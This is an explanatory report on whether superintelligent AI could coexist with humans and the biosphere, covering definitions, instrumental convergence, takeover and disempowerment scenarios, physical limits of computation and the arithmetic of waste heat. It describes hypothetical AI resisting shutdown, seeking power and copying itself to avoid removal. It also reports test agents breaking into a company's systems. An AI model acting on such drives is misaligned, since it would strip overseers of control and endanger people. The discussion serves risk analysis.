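# Whether superintelligent systems could coexist with biological life

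## What superintelligence, biological life and coexistence mean here

A superintelligence is a hypothetical machine that would think far better than any human. Most writers on the subject ask whether people could control it. A related question is whether people and the rest of life on Earth could continue to exist alongside it for centuries or longer, whoever was in charge. Answers range from a firm no to a fairly confident yes, partly because people disagree about machines, physics and economics, and partly because they mean different things by "coexistence". One person may mean that humanity stays free and the natural world stays healthy, while another would count the survival of a few people.

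In this report, biological life means everything made of cells, from bacteria to people. The biosphere is all of that life, together with the soil, water and air that living things inhabit and help maintain.

### Definitions that start from the human mind

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the oldest definition of superintelligence still in use, a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good, a British mathematician, reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human ability far behind. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it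 was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, and most work on the subject has since focused on that condition.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defined superintelligence as any intellect that thinks far better than humans do in nearly every field of interest. It need not be a machine. According to Brundage's review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), Bostrom also considered genetically enhanced people and vast networks of humans and computers, though he thought AI the most plausible route. In October 2025 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute launched the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The petition has more than 71,000 signatures, and its preamble describes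 superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

The definitions vary in how many machines they compare with how many people. Good compared one machine with one man. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, the MIT professor Max Tegmark said that a cluster of AIs collectively smarter than all eight billion people would certainly qualify. In this report, a superintelligence is a system, or a group of systems, that far exceeds humans in practically every task that takes thought.

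Definitions of this kind set a minimum level of ability but no maximum. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, lists constraints on the human brain. It runs on about 20 watts, it has to fit inside a skull, and its neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a modern processor runs roughly ten million times faster. Machines don't have these constraints, but it is less clear how much more capable that would make them. Brundage quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who suspected in 2015 that AI might be limited by exponentially growing complexity, which may also limit human intelligence. (Bengio later signed a public statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.) "Superintelligence" therefore covers both a machine comfortably more capable than the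 best humans and one near the physical limits of computation, and coexisting with the first could be very different from coexisting with the second.

### Misalignment and instrumental convergence

A misaligned system has goals that differ from those its makers intended. Carlsmith's example is an AI that runs an electrical grid. Its designers mean it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it send power to only one of them during certain storms. The system is competently doing something nobody wanted, rather than malfunctioning. Carlsmith compares it to an employee who steals from the company, as opposed to one who gives a bad presentation. This misalignment harms the town that loses power but does not endanger humanity.

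An indifferent system, whose goals give living things no weight either way, is of more concern for the survival of life. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued against relying on greater intelligence to make such a system care. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at finding means to ends, and argued that more or less any level of it could be combined with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Even if there are moral truths that would motivate any fully rational being, an agent could be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty grasps them. The thesis is about which goals are possible, and it leaves open which ones real machines, built by people and trained on human material, are likely to have.

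Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals share the same intermediate aims. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the example of a machine whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play once it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Bostrom extends the reasoning to other aims, including keeping one's present goals, getting smarter, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Living things take up space, use energy and are made of matter that might serve some other purpose, so a machine seeking resources could have a reason to displace them without being hostile to them.

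A little experimental evidence comes from an OpenAI study, described by Carlsmith, in which two teams of AIs played hide and seek in a simulated room with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. The hiders even locked a ramp away before the seekers could reach it. The setting was simple and competitive, and Carlsmith suspects that the researchers designed it to see whether tool use would emerge, so the study shows the mechanism operating but not how strong it would be elsewhere.

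Carlsmith also insists that instrumental convergence is an empirical claim and could fail. The grid controller might plan cleverly in favour of one town but never consider plans that involve gaining power, perhaps because training had removed that habit. But a system able to see that more power would serve its goal would then have to ignore that fact every time, which strikes him as "a delicate dance".

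### Degrees of coexistence

Coexistence means the lasting survival of biological life alongside superintelligent systems, and it comes in degrees. At least four outcomes go by the name:

- some humans stay alive, perhaps very few;
- most of the people now living survive the arrival of superintelligence;
- humanity goes on governing itself;
- the wider biosphere persists.

Self-government and the survival of most people both require that some humans survive. Otherwise, each outcome could easily occur without the others. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's whom Brundage quotes, imagined an AI instructed to keep humans "safe and happy" that entombs everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Everybody now living might survive that, but nobody would govern anything, and the machine would need to supply the drips but not to preserve forests or oceans. In a less grotesque version, a few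 thousand people would live with some crops in a sealed habitat, much as some species now survive only in zoos, while the rest of the planet was given over to machinery.

In the opposite case, the biosphere survives without humans. Bacteria lived on Earth for more than three billion years before there were people, and some live deep in rock, far from sunlight. A catastrophe could end humanity and leave bacteria, along with many plants and insects, largely unaffected. The claim that "life" would survive superintelligence may therefore be true even if humans die out.

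Losing control need not mean death. People decide what happens to chimpanzees' forests, and chimpanzees still exist. Carlsmith set out to assess the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity by systems it had lost control of, which might or might not include extinction. He briefly considers people sharing power with a misaligned system because they cannot remove it, for instance because it has made too many backup copies of itself. He doubts that such arrangements would be stable, since a system with long-range goals would still have reasons to gain more power. People might also give up control on purpose. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, describes a scenario called "AI 2040" in which humanity willingly hands all power to trustworthy superintelligences that then run the world on its behalf, and everyone survives and presumably lives well.

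Coexistence, as used here, also has to last, so eighty peaceful years followed by extinction would not qualify. Duration alone is not enough, because a remnant could last for a million years after a transition that killed nearly everyone.

### The main positions

Landry and Ellen hold that coexistence is impossible in principle. They argue that once machines can maintain themselves without human labour, selection among them will gradually make Earth fit for machines and unfit for life, whatever goals the machines began with.

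Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would be fatal unless it cared about us, and they see no sign that anyone knows how to make it care. Both belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers argue in *The Problem* (2024) that if people build superintelligence with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. They think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still avert this. Christiano, who works on giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, is uncertain what would happen to people after machines took over, partly because keeping them alive would take so few of the machines' resources. Thompson thinks coexistence is possible under fairly weak conditions, which many different machines and circumstances would meet. Lovelock and Levin expect machines and living things to depend on each other, so that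 machines would have their own reasons to keep the living world going.

These arguments concern different outcomes. The MIRI position is about humans, while Landry and Ellen's is about organic life in general. If machines did depend on the biosphere, that would protect the biosphere but not necessarily people, since a machine could need plankton without needing humans. Someone could consistently think that bacteria are safe, that some humans would probably survive, and that human self-government is doomed.

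### Replacement as an aim

Whether life could persist beside superintelligence is a separate question from whether it should, and some people regard replacement as acceptable or even as the goal. On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, wrote on the social network X that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system, and Musk was comparing humanity to it. *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act*, from Oligarch Watch, quotes an earlier post in which he made the same comparison. Torres reports that many readers of the October post, including the AI critic Gary Marcus and Dean Ball of OpenAI, took it to mean that machines should succeed our species. The post is also consistent with a milder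 reading, in which people launch the machines and then carry on with their lives.

Torres, a persistent critic of such ideas, argued in *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally* (2025) that many technology leaders share a worldview in which digital successors to humanity count as progress. The 2026 essay adds an objection about consent. Torres writes that approximately none of the world's 8.3 billion people want superintelligence to take over, and that those who favour a handover have not thought through how it would unfold. The "approximately none" is rhetoric, but the objection requires only that most people have never agreed. Carlsmith is more sympathetic to sharing power with AI systems but makes a compatible point. He thinks it may turn out to be right, especially if the systems are conscious and cooperative, but that humanity should choose it knowingly.

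None of this bears on what is possible. Someone appalled by the idea of replacement may still believe that it is unavoidable. The public debate about extinction also seems to be mostly about matters other than values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast gave about AI, and compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, the two sides differed mainly over causes and forecasts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. One podcast is a narrow sample, and its guests may include few people who are indifferent to extinction.

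### The public argument of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation on X. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound calm in the press express fear in private. The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). It drew so much attention because Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, responded that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and added that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us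 all’* notes that the figure was his own, not Anthropic's, and that he rates the risk from current models as low.

Estimates like this one are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes, periods and conditions, and a person could accept all four of those given here without contradiction. Hubinger's is for the death of every human within ten years. Tegmark told CBS News that the probability is "way above 50%" that people lose control within a few decades if an unfettered race to build superintelligent robots goes ahead. People could lose control and still survive. Carlsmith's figure, about 5% in 2021 and more than 10% a year later, was for permanent disempowerment by 2070. MIRI's researchers speak of extinction if someone builds superintelligence with today's methods.

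No existing system is a superintelligence by any of the definitions above. AI agents can already work alone and together, and in the summer of 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that today's systems are nowhere near matching humans' general capabilities. Tegmark thinks AI is getting very close to outsmarting humans, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that could take anywhere from one to ten years.

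## Superintelligence defined by physical limits

A physical-limit definition measures a superintelligence by how close it comes to the physical bounds on computation, energy use and action. Some writers use this measure instead of a comparison with people, to distinguish a machine slightly more capable than the best humans from one that is far more capable.

Defining superintelligence by physical limits avoids having to guess how future machines will work. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd described the steady improvement of computers as a law of human ingenuity, not of nature, and expected it to break down at some point. The speed of light and the constants of quantum mechanics and gravity, however, apply to every computer anyone could build, including designs nobody has thought of yet. Writers disagree about which physical quantity matters most, so there are several related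 definitions and no agreed formula.

### Computation, energy and technology

Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, imagined an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, and calculated how fast it could run and how much information it could store if its designers had perfect control of its matter. By this measure, a machine is superintelligent to the extent that its computation approaches the physical limit for its matter and energy.

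In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed classifying civilisations by whether they command power on the scale of a planet (Type I), a star (Type II) or a galaxy (Type III). Carl Sagan later made the scale continuous with the formula K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10, where P is power in watts, which puts the three types at 10¹⁶, 10²⁶ and 10³⁶ watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts and scores 0.73. The scale is easy to apply, but it measures only power use, so a civilisation that learned to do the same thinking and building with a tenth of the energy would score 0.1 lower.

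Bostrom (2024) considers the limits of technology in general. *Deep Utopia*, his book about what people would do with themselves if AI went well, describes "technological maturity", a state in which control over nature is close to the greatest that anyone could ever achieve. He expects human labour to be obsolete by then and human nature to be entirely malleable. Some things would still be impossible, as *New Book Summary*, a digest of the book, notes. Bostrom has also conjectured that civilisation will reach this state. According to the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, the hypothesis is that every capability physics allows will eventually be obtained, provided that scientific and technological effort does not cease. The proviso matters for coexistence because a catastrophe or a decision to stop would count as ceasing.

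In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies their book, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that human brains are far from the limits of physical possibility and that machines could approach those limits. They illustrate this with the gap in speed between transistors and neurons. Even if the work of one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations one after another, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person, getting through a year's thought in under an hour. They present this as a possibility on existing hardware, not a forecast, and it covers only how fast a machine could think, not how well.

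### Erasing information produces heat

A computer must turn a minimum amount of energy into heat only when an operation loses information. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann speculated that every logical operation had this minimum, and Lloyd recounts how the physicist Rolf Landauer corrected him.

Take an operation that resets a bit to 0 whatever its value was before. Two possible starting states lead to one final state, and nobody who sees the 0 can tell what preceded it. The underlying laws of physics don't merge states in this way, so the lost information must go somewhere. If it moves to another bit, the computer has not really erased it. If it goes into the jostling of molecules, the result is heat. The minimum for each erased bit is

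E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of the surroundings that take up the heat, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain's 20 watts would pay for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures every second. The cost falls with temperature, so at 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of deep space, the same power would pay for a hundred times as many.

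Landauer's limit therefore applies to erasing information, and a computer might in principle avoid most erasure. Flipping a bit erases nothing, because a second flip restores it. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer could carry out any computation using only reversible steps like this one. Each step could draw its energy from a battery and return it afterwards. Engineers have built electronic circuits on this principle that waste considerably less energy than ordinary ones.

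Lloyd concludes that computation need not produce heat in principle, but that every actual computer will, including the ultimate laptop. Real components suffer random disturbances that cause errors, and a computer that corrects its errors has to discard the record of them, which releases at least kT ln 2 of heat per error.

### Energy sets a top speed

The energy a computer contains limits its speed, whether or not any of that energy turns into heat. Margolus and Levitin proved this bound in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*.

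To compute, a system has to change from one state into another that is fully distinguishable from it. In quantum mechanics a state is a mixture of components with different energies. Each component behaves like the hand of a clock that turns at a speed proportional to its energy. The system has reached a fully distinct state when the hands, weighted by how much each contributes, point in directions that cancel out. If E is the average energy above the lowest level the system can have, and h is Planck's constant, this cannot happen sooner than

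t = h / 4E.

The proof takes only a few lines. Margolus and Levitin write the overlap between the starting state and the later one as S(t), which is 1 at the start and 0 when the two states are fully distinct. They then apply the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which is true for any x of zero or more, to each component. Adding the components up gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S,

where Re and Im are the real and imaginary parts. When S is zero both parts are zero, which leaves 4Et/h ≥ 1. Earlier bounds had used the spread of a system's energy instead of its average. Since the spread can be as large as one likes while the average stays small, those bounds left open the possibility of a computer with very little energy and unlimited speed.

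A system with energy E can switch back and forth between two states at a rate of up to 4E/h, where h is Planck's constant. Margolus and Levitin found that the limit for a long sequence of different states is half that rate, or about 3 × 10³³ operations a second per joule. Lloyd used the faster rate. One kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules (E = mc²), so his one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the work among many processors would not raise the total, because each would have only part of the energy and run more slowly.

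Such a laptop would be impractical. All of its matter would have to turn into energy, and Lloyd compares the contents of its memory, at several hundred million degrees, to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations, correcting the errors would require it to take in and give off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun, through the surface of a one-litre box. Lloyd considers this a good reason to run the laptop more slowly.

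Lloyd also gives a lower figure for a machine made of ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and the ordinary forces between nuclei and electrons did the processing, the machine could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second without exploding, which is about fifty billion times slower than the ultimate laptop. This machine also faces obstacles, including the time needed to move data in and out of so large a memory, and Lloyd warns that designers may never reach any of the limits.

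Small systems can reach the Margolus–Levitin bound. According to Lloyd, existing quantum logic gates already run at the maximum speed for the energy used in the operation, though this is a minute fraction of the energy in their mass. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies all the systems that reach the bound and finds that they must be in highly constrained states. A system whose state gives some probability to every possible condition, as anything in thermal equilibrium does, can never quite reach it. The figure of 5 × 10⁵⁰ is best read as an upper limit that real machines will stay well below.

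### Distance slows large machines down

A bigger computer can have more energy and more memory, but its parts take longer to communicate. No signal travels faster than light, so a message needs at least 2R/c to cross a machine of radius R, where c is the speed of light. In the ultimate laptop, which is about ten centimetres wide, each bit could flip roughly ten billion times before a signal crossed it. Lloyd infers that such a machine would be good at tasks that divide into many independent parts and less good at long chains of reasoning in which each step depends on the last. Compressing the computer would shorten the delay. In the extreme case of a black hole, a signal would travel around it in about the time one bit takes to flip, but a one-kilogram black hole would evaporate in around 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

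The delays become more noticeable at larger scales. Light takes about 0.04 seconds to travel the width of Earth and 17 minutes to travel the width of Earth's orbit. To a mind that ran 10,000 times faster than a human's, the first delay would seem like seven minutes and the second like almost four months. The parts of a very large, very fast machine would have to make most of their decisions without input from the other parts, so the machine might resemble a society more than a single mind.

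### Where brains and chips stand

Nobody knows how much computing a brain does, so comparing it with these limits requires an estimate. A brain has tens of billions of neurons, perhaps a hundred billion, each with thousands of connections. If an average connection carries about one signal a second, the total is somewhere between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ signals a second. In a 2020 report, Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ operations a second was more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and his main method gave a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. A leading AI chip of 2026 performs very roughly 10¹⁶ operations a second, at low numerical precision, on one or two kilowatts.

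| System | Power or energy | Rate per second |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 20 watts | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations (estimates) |
| Leading AI chip, 2026 | 1,000 to 2,000 watts | about 10¹⁶ low-precision operations |
| Landauer's limit at 300 kelvin | 20 watts | 7 × 10²¹ bits erased |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter | not specified | about 10⁴⁰ operations |
| One kilogram turned wholly into energy | 9 × 10¹⁶ joules | about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations |

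The rows count different things, since a multiplication on a chip takes many elementary steps and a signal between neurons may do more or less work than a multiplication. But the gaps are too large for the choice of unit to explain. A chip uses about 10⁻¹³ joules for one operation, which is enough for some 35 million bit erasures at Landauer's limit. One low-precision operation loses more than one bit, but far fewer than millions.

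The table doesn't show whether brains or chips use energy better. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it is about five times as efficient as a chip that uses a kilowatt. If it performs 10¹³, the chip is twenty times as efficient as the brain. Wilczek (2019), a physicist and Nobel laureate, noted in *Ecology of Intelligence* that brains use all three dimensions, repair themselves and have thousands of connections per unit, against perhaps a hundred in the semiconductor technology of the time. But he thought the senses mostly fall well short of physical limits. Human vision samples a narrow part of the spectrum, reduces it to three crude averages and ignores polarisation, which machines can detect. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the brain's hardware is nowhere near the limits. But a machine with a million times the hardware wouldn't necessarily be a million times as clever, and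 that phrase may not mean anything.

### Whether software has a level of intelligence

The number of operations a system performs does not measure its intelligence. Lloyd holds in *Computational capacity of the universe* that every physical system registers and processes information merely by existing. A kilogram of hot gas, for example, changes state at a tremendous rate but does not think. A definition of superintelligence based on physical limits must therefore also include what the operations achieve, and some critics think that people usually specify this badly.

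In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, argues that software has no level of intelligence of its own. He writes the behaviour of an AI as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the program, f₂ is the hardware or other interpreter that runs it, and f₃ is the environment in which it succeeds or fails. The same program may do something quite different if the interpreter or environment changes, so a claim about how well f₁ performs that leaves out the other two is subjective. Bennett calls the mistake of judging software on its own "computational dualism", after Descartes' idea that an immaterial mind steers the body through the pineal gland.

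His main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that many researchers once took to be the most intelligent possible. AIXI gives the most weight to the simplest explanation of its observations, and it measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that would reproduce them. But a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. In 2015 Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, who had invented AIXI, showed that a bad choice of machine undermines every claim that the agent is optimal. AIXI is the most intelligent agent only by a standard that uses the same machine.

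The objection is a good one against ranking programs in the abstract, but it is much weaker against a physical-limit definition, which measures the whole system, including its hardware, energy supply and waste heat. Bennett himself proposes an upper bound for whole systems. Roughly, the best system learns a task from the fewest examples by adopting the least specific rule that still gets the task right, and its body allows it to express such rules. In a later survey, *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), Bennett counts one system as more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and more, and he includes efficient use of data and energy in the comparison. This is similar to measuring how much a physical machine can do with its resources.

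*Intelligence as Computation* (2024) offers a different reply, treating intelligence as a kind of computation. It holds that digital, analog and quantum computers all have the same power in principle, so the mind needs no special place apart from the body. But "in principle" leaves out time and energy, which differ from one machine to another. The reply shows that different hardware can do the same computations, but Bennett's point is that it may not do them equally well.

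Bennett also concludes that artificial general intelligence will be safer, though more limited, than people have theorised. The claim about limits is plausible if the comparison is with AIXI, which nobody could build because it requires an uncomputable calculation. The claim about safety is harder to support, because his bound doesn't specify where humans fall and so leaves open how far above them a finite, embodied machine could be.

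### Whether intelligence is a single scale

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, objected in 2017 to the idea of "smarter than humans". He thinks intelligence is a bundle of many abilities. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, and a squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Engineers can't optimise everything at once, so he expected many specialised machine minds that would exceed humans in some ways but not in all. He also asked why anyone assumes that the limit of intelligence is far above us, since humans may already be near it.

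Physical-limit definitions don't need a single scale. Speed, memory, energy, heat and signal delay are separate quantities that designers have to trade off, much as Kelly expects. Systems can also be compared without a single number. Under Bennett's rule, neither of two systems ranks above the other if each can do something the other can't, but a system that can do everything humans can and more ranks above them. Whether anyone could build such a system is an empirical question. Kelly was writing when the most impressive AIs each did one thing, and single systems that write, program and prove theorems have since made his prediction of narrow, specialised minds look less plausible.

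His question about the maximum is harder to answer. The table shows a great deal of unused room for computation, but how much more ability this would bring depends on the task. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player already exists, so more computation wouldn't improve play. Some other tasks are so difficult that even enormous amounts of computation would barely help.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that superiority on every dimension may be unnecessary, because being much better at one or two things could be enough for a decisive advantage. They mention the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered. The example is less clear than they suggest, because the conquistadors also had local allies and brought diseases that killed a large part of the population. But the general point still holds, since a machine that was superb at engineering and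 strategy might displace people even if it couldn't appreciate humor.

### What a machine at the limits could not do

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, is wary of claims that no machine will ever do something. Earlier writers said machines would never invent logical proofs or beat top players at Go, and machines later did both. Fox, a physicist, nevertheless thinks that no machine will break the laws of physics or compute a function that an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory could not. A quantum computer could calculate anything a physical system can by simulating that system, and an ordinary computer could simulate the quantum computer, though far more slowly. A superintelligence could not, for example, have a general method for telling whether any given program will eventually stop, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method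 exists. The premise that a computer can simulate any physical system is well supported but not provable.

It would also be unable to solve some computable problems. Suppose a machine has to find the one correct setting of a row of switches and can only do so by trying every setting. Each additional switch doubles the work. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd estimated that the whole universe could have performed about 10¹²⁰ operations since it began, which is not enough to try every setting of 400 switches. The ultimate laptop would be about fifty billion times faster than the computer made of ordinary matter, but it could handle only about 35 more switches in the same time. Many real problems have shortcuts that a clever machine would look for, but extra energy helps very little with problems that don't.

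Forecasting has a similar limit. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow by a constant factor in equal periods of time. If they double every d days, a forecast remains useful for

T = d × log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error).

If errors double every two days and the initial measurements are accurate to 0.05 degrees, a forecast will be wrong by 5 degrees after about 13 days, which in this example makes it useless. Each tenfold improvement in accuracy adds 6.6 days, so measurements a million times as accurate would add about 40 days. To forecast the weather a year ahead, the machine would need to know the temperature everywhere to within about 6 × 10⁻⁵⁵ degrees. At that precision the temperature of air has no meaning, since temperature is an average over moving molecules.

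The calculation overstates how well a forecaster could do, because it assumes a perfect model of the atmosphere and unlimited computing power, leaving measurement as the only limit. In the real atmosphere, small disturbances grow faster than large ones. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this might set a fixed limit on how far ahead the weather can be forecast, however much measurements improve.

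An article in The Conversation uses limits like these to argue that AI could not escape human control. It reasons that intelligence requires prediction and the universe is random in its details, so a growing intelligence would eventually stop improving. The article then considers the reply that the universe may only look random to us, and that a superintelligence might find hidden variables that make it predictable. Neither argument works very well. Chaotic systems can be deterministic, so discovering that the universe is deterministic would not make measurements precise enough to predict them. But a limit on prediction does not protect people, because a machine could stay within it and still predict far better than they do, and it could build a better battery without knowing next year's weather.

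A machine could also control some of what it could not predict. A gardener who doesn't know when it will rain can water from a tap. With enough energy, a superintelligence could enclose what it cared about, keep large reserves and correct errors as they appeared. These methods work less well for a forest or an ocean, where many species react to one another and an intervention may cause damage decades later. A machine would have the same difficulty foreseeing how its own copies would change over centuries, which affects whether anyone could keep such machines under control.

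Research also takes time. Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds up progress. Experiments on ageing take months or years because researchers must wait for cells to grow, and physicists a thousand times cleverer would still need a particle collider. Simulations can save time, but only by leaving something out, and somebody has to check whether the omission mattered. Kelly accepts that AI would speed up science considerably. A fast machine could also run many experiments at once and choose better ones, so his argument is stronger against an overnight transformation than against one over several decades.

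### Capability without goals

Defining superintelligence by physical limits sets a ceiling on its capability and ties its computing to energy and heat. To compute more, a machine must obtain more power, erase fewer bits per result or operate somewhere colder. Nearly all the power it uses becomes heat, which it must release into its surroundings. These constraints apply whatever the machine's goals, and they make it possible to ask how much power and land, in watts and square kilometres, a superintelligence would leave for biological life.

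The definition doesn't specify a machine's goals or whether it would expand until it reached its limits. Two machines could run equally close to Landauer's limit while one counted grains of sand and the other looked after a rainforest. Instrumental convergence gives a machine a reason to expand, since more energy is useful for most goals, but the strength of that reason depends on the goal. Extra energy wouldn't help a machine asked to solve noughts and crosses, whereas one asked for the longest possible weather forecast might cover a continent with instruments to extend it by another 6.6 days.

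## Land, power and waste heat on Earth

Machines could make Earth uninhabitable just by using more and more power, even if they were not hostile to living things. Nearly all the energy they used would end up as heat, and the equipment that supplied it would take up room. Simple arithmetic is enough to estimate roughly how large a machine economy could become before it displaced life, but how soon it could reach that size is much less certain.

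### Counting doublings

Data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that their use grew by 17% that year, while world demand for electricity grew by 3%. In its latest outlook, the agency expects data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). It thinks shortages of grid connections, memory chips and power equipment are slowing their growth.

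Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, or an average of 240 watts per square metre of its surface. Starting from 55 gigawatts, machines' power use would reach 1% of the absorbed sunlight after about 14 doublings and 100% after about 21. Most of that growth would come in the last few doublings. After the first ten, machines would use almost three times as much energy as humanity does now, but still less than 0.05% of the sunlight Earth absorbs.

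The energy use of data centres is a low starting point, because a self-sufficient machine economy, one that could mine, build, power and repair everything it needed without human labour, would also have to run smelters and factories. But starting instead from humanity's total energy use, about 20 terawatts or some 370 times that of data centres, would remove only eight or nine doublings.

### How much the heat would warm the planet

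A planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Each square metre of a surface at absolute temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and the atmosphere lets part of this escape. When machines add heat, the planet warms until it radiates as much as it receives. If the added heat is a fraction x of the absorbed sunlight, and the atmosphere lets the same share of radiation through as before, T⁴ has to rise by a factor of 1 + x. The warming is therefore

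ΔT = T₀ [(1 + x)^(1/4) − 1],

where T₀ is Earth's present average surface temperature, 288 kelvin or 15 °C. The fourth power makes the planet fairly good at shedding heat. Doubling the heat it receives raises its absolute temperature by only 19%, but 19% of 288 kelvin is 54 degrees.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, used this formula to estimate how long a planet could support a growing technological civilisation. They collected several levels of warming that would threaten life. Ecological models suggest that a rapid warming of 6 °C might collapse biodiversity worldwide, because species depend on one another. At 12 °C of warming, heat stress could make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for humans and other placental mammals. At around 42 °C, large amounts of water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere and escape to space, so the planet would gradually lose its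 oceans.

The table shows these temperatures with the number of doublings since 2025. The last column assumes that data centres' electricity use keeps growing at its 2025 rate, doubling every 4.4 years.

| Waste heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming | Doublings | Years, doubling every year | Years, doubling every 2 years | Years, doubling every 4.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 °C | 14.4 | 14 | 29 | 64 |
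| 9% | 6 °C | 17.5 | 18 | 35 | 77 |
| 18% | 12 °C | 18.6 | 19 | 37 | 82 |
| 72% | 42 °C | 20.6 | 21 | 41 | 91 |
| 100% | 54 °C | 21.1 | 21 | 42 | 93 |

Once waste heat became noticeable, people would have little time to react. If it doubled every year, warming would rise from 0.7 °C to 6 °C in about three years.

The warming figures are probably too low because the formula leaves out the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, which is a greenhouse gas. Balbi and Lingam compared the formula with a climate simulation of heavily industrialised regions in 2100. The formula gave 0.36 °C of warming, and the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. The heating in the first row of the table is 2.4 watts per square metre, close to the 2.7 that human greenhouse gases now add. Climate scientists usually expect about 3 °C of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. At that sensitivity, the heating in the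 first row would eventually cause nearly 2 °C of warming, compared with the 0.7 °C in the table.

Waste heat is currently a minor problem. Averaged over the planet's surface, human waste heat is 0.04 watts per square metre, nearly seventy times less than the greenhouse effect of humanity's emissions. But it grows with energy use, and it would remain even if every power station stopped emitting carbon dioxide. In 1969 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko calculated that, at the growth rate of the time, human heat would be comparable to the heat Earth receives from the Sun in less than two hundred years. Balbi and Lingam find that growth of 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about a thousand years of the start of its industrial growth. They also cite Eric Chaisson's 2008 estimate of roughly 10 °C of warming in 350 years. The dates differ mainly because the forecasts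 are based on different growth rates.

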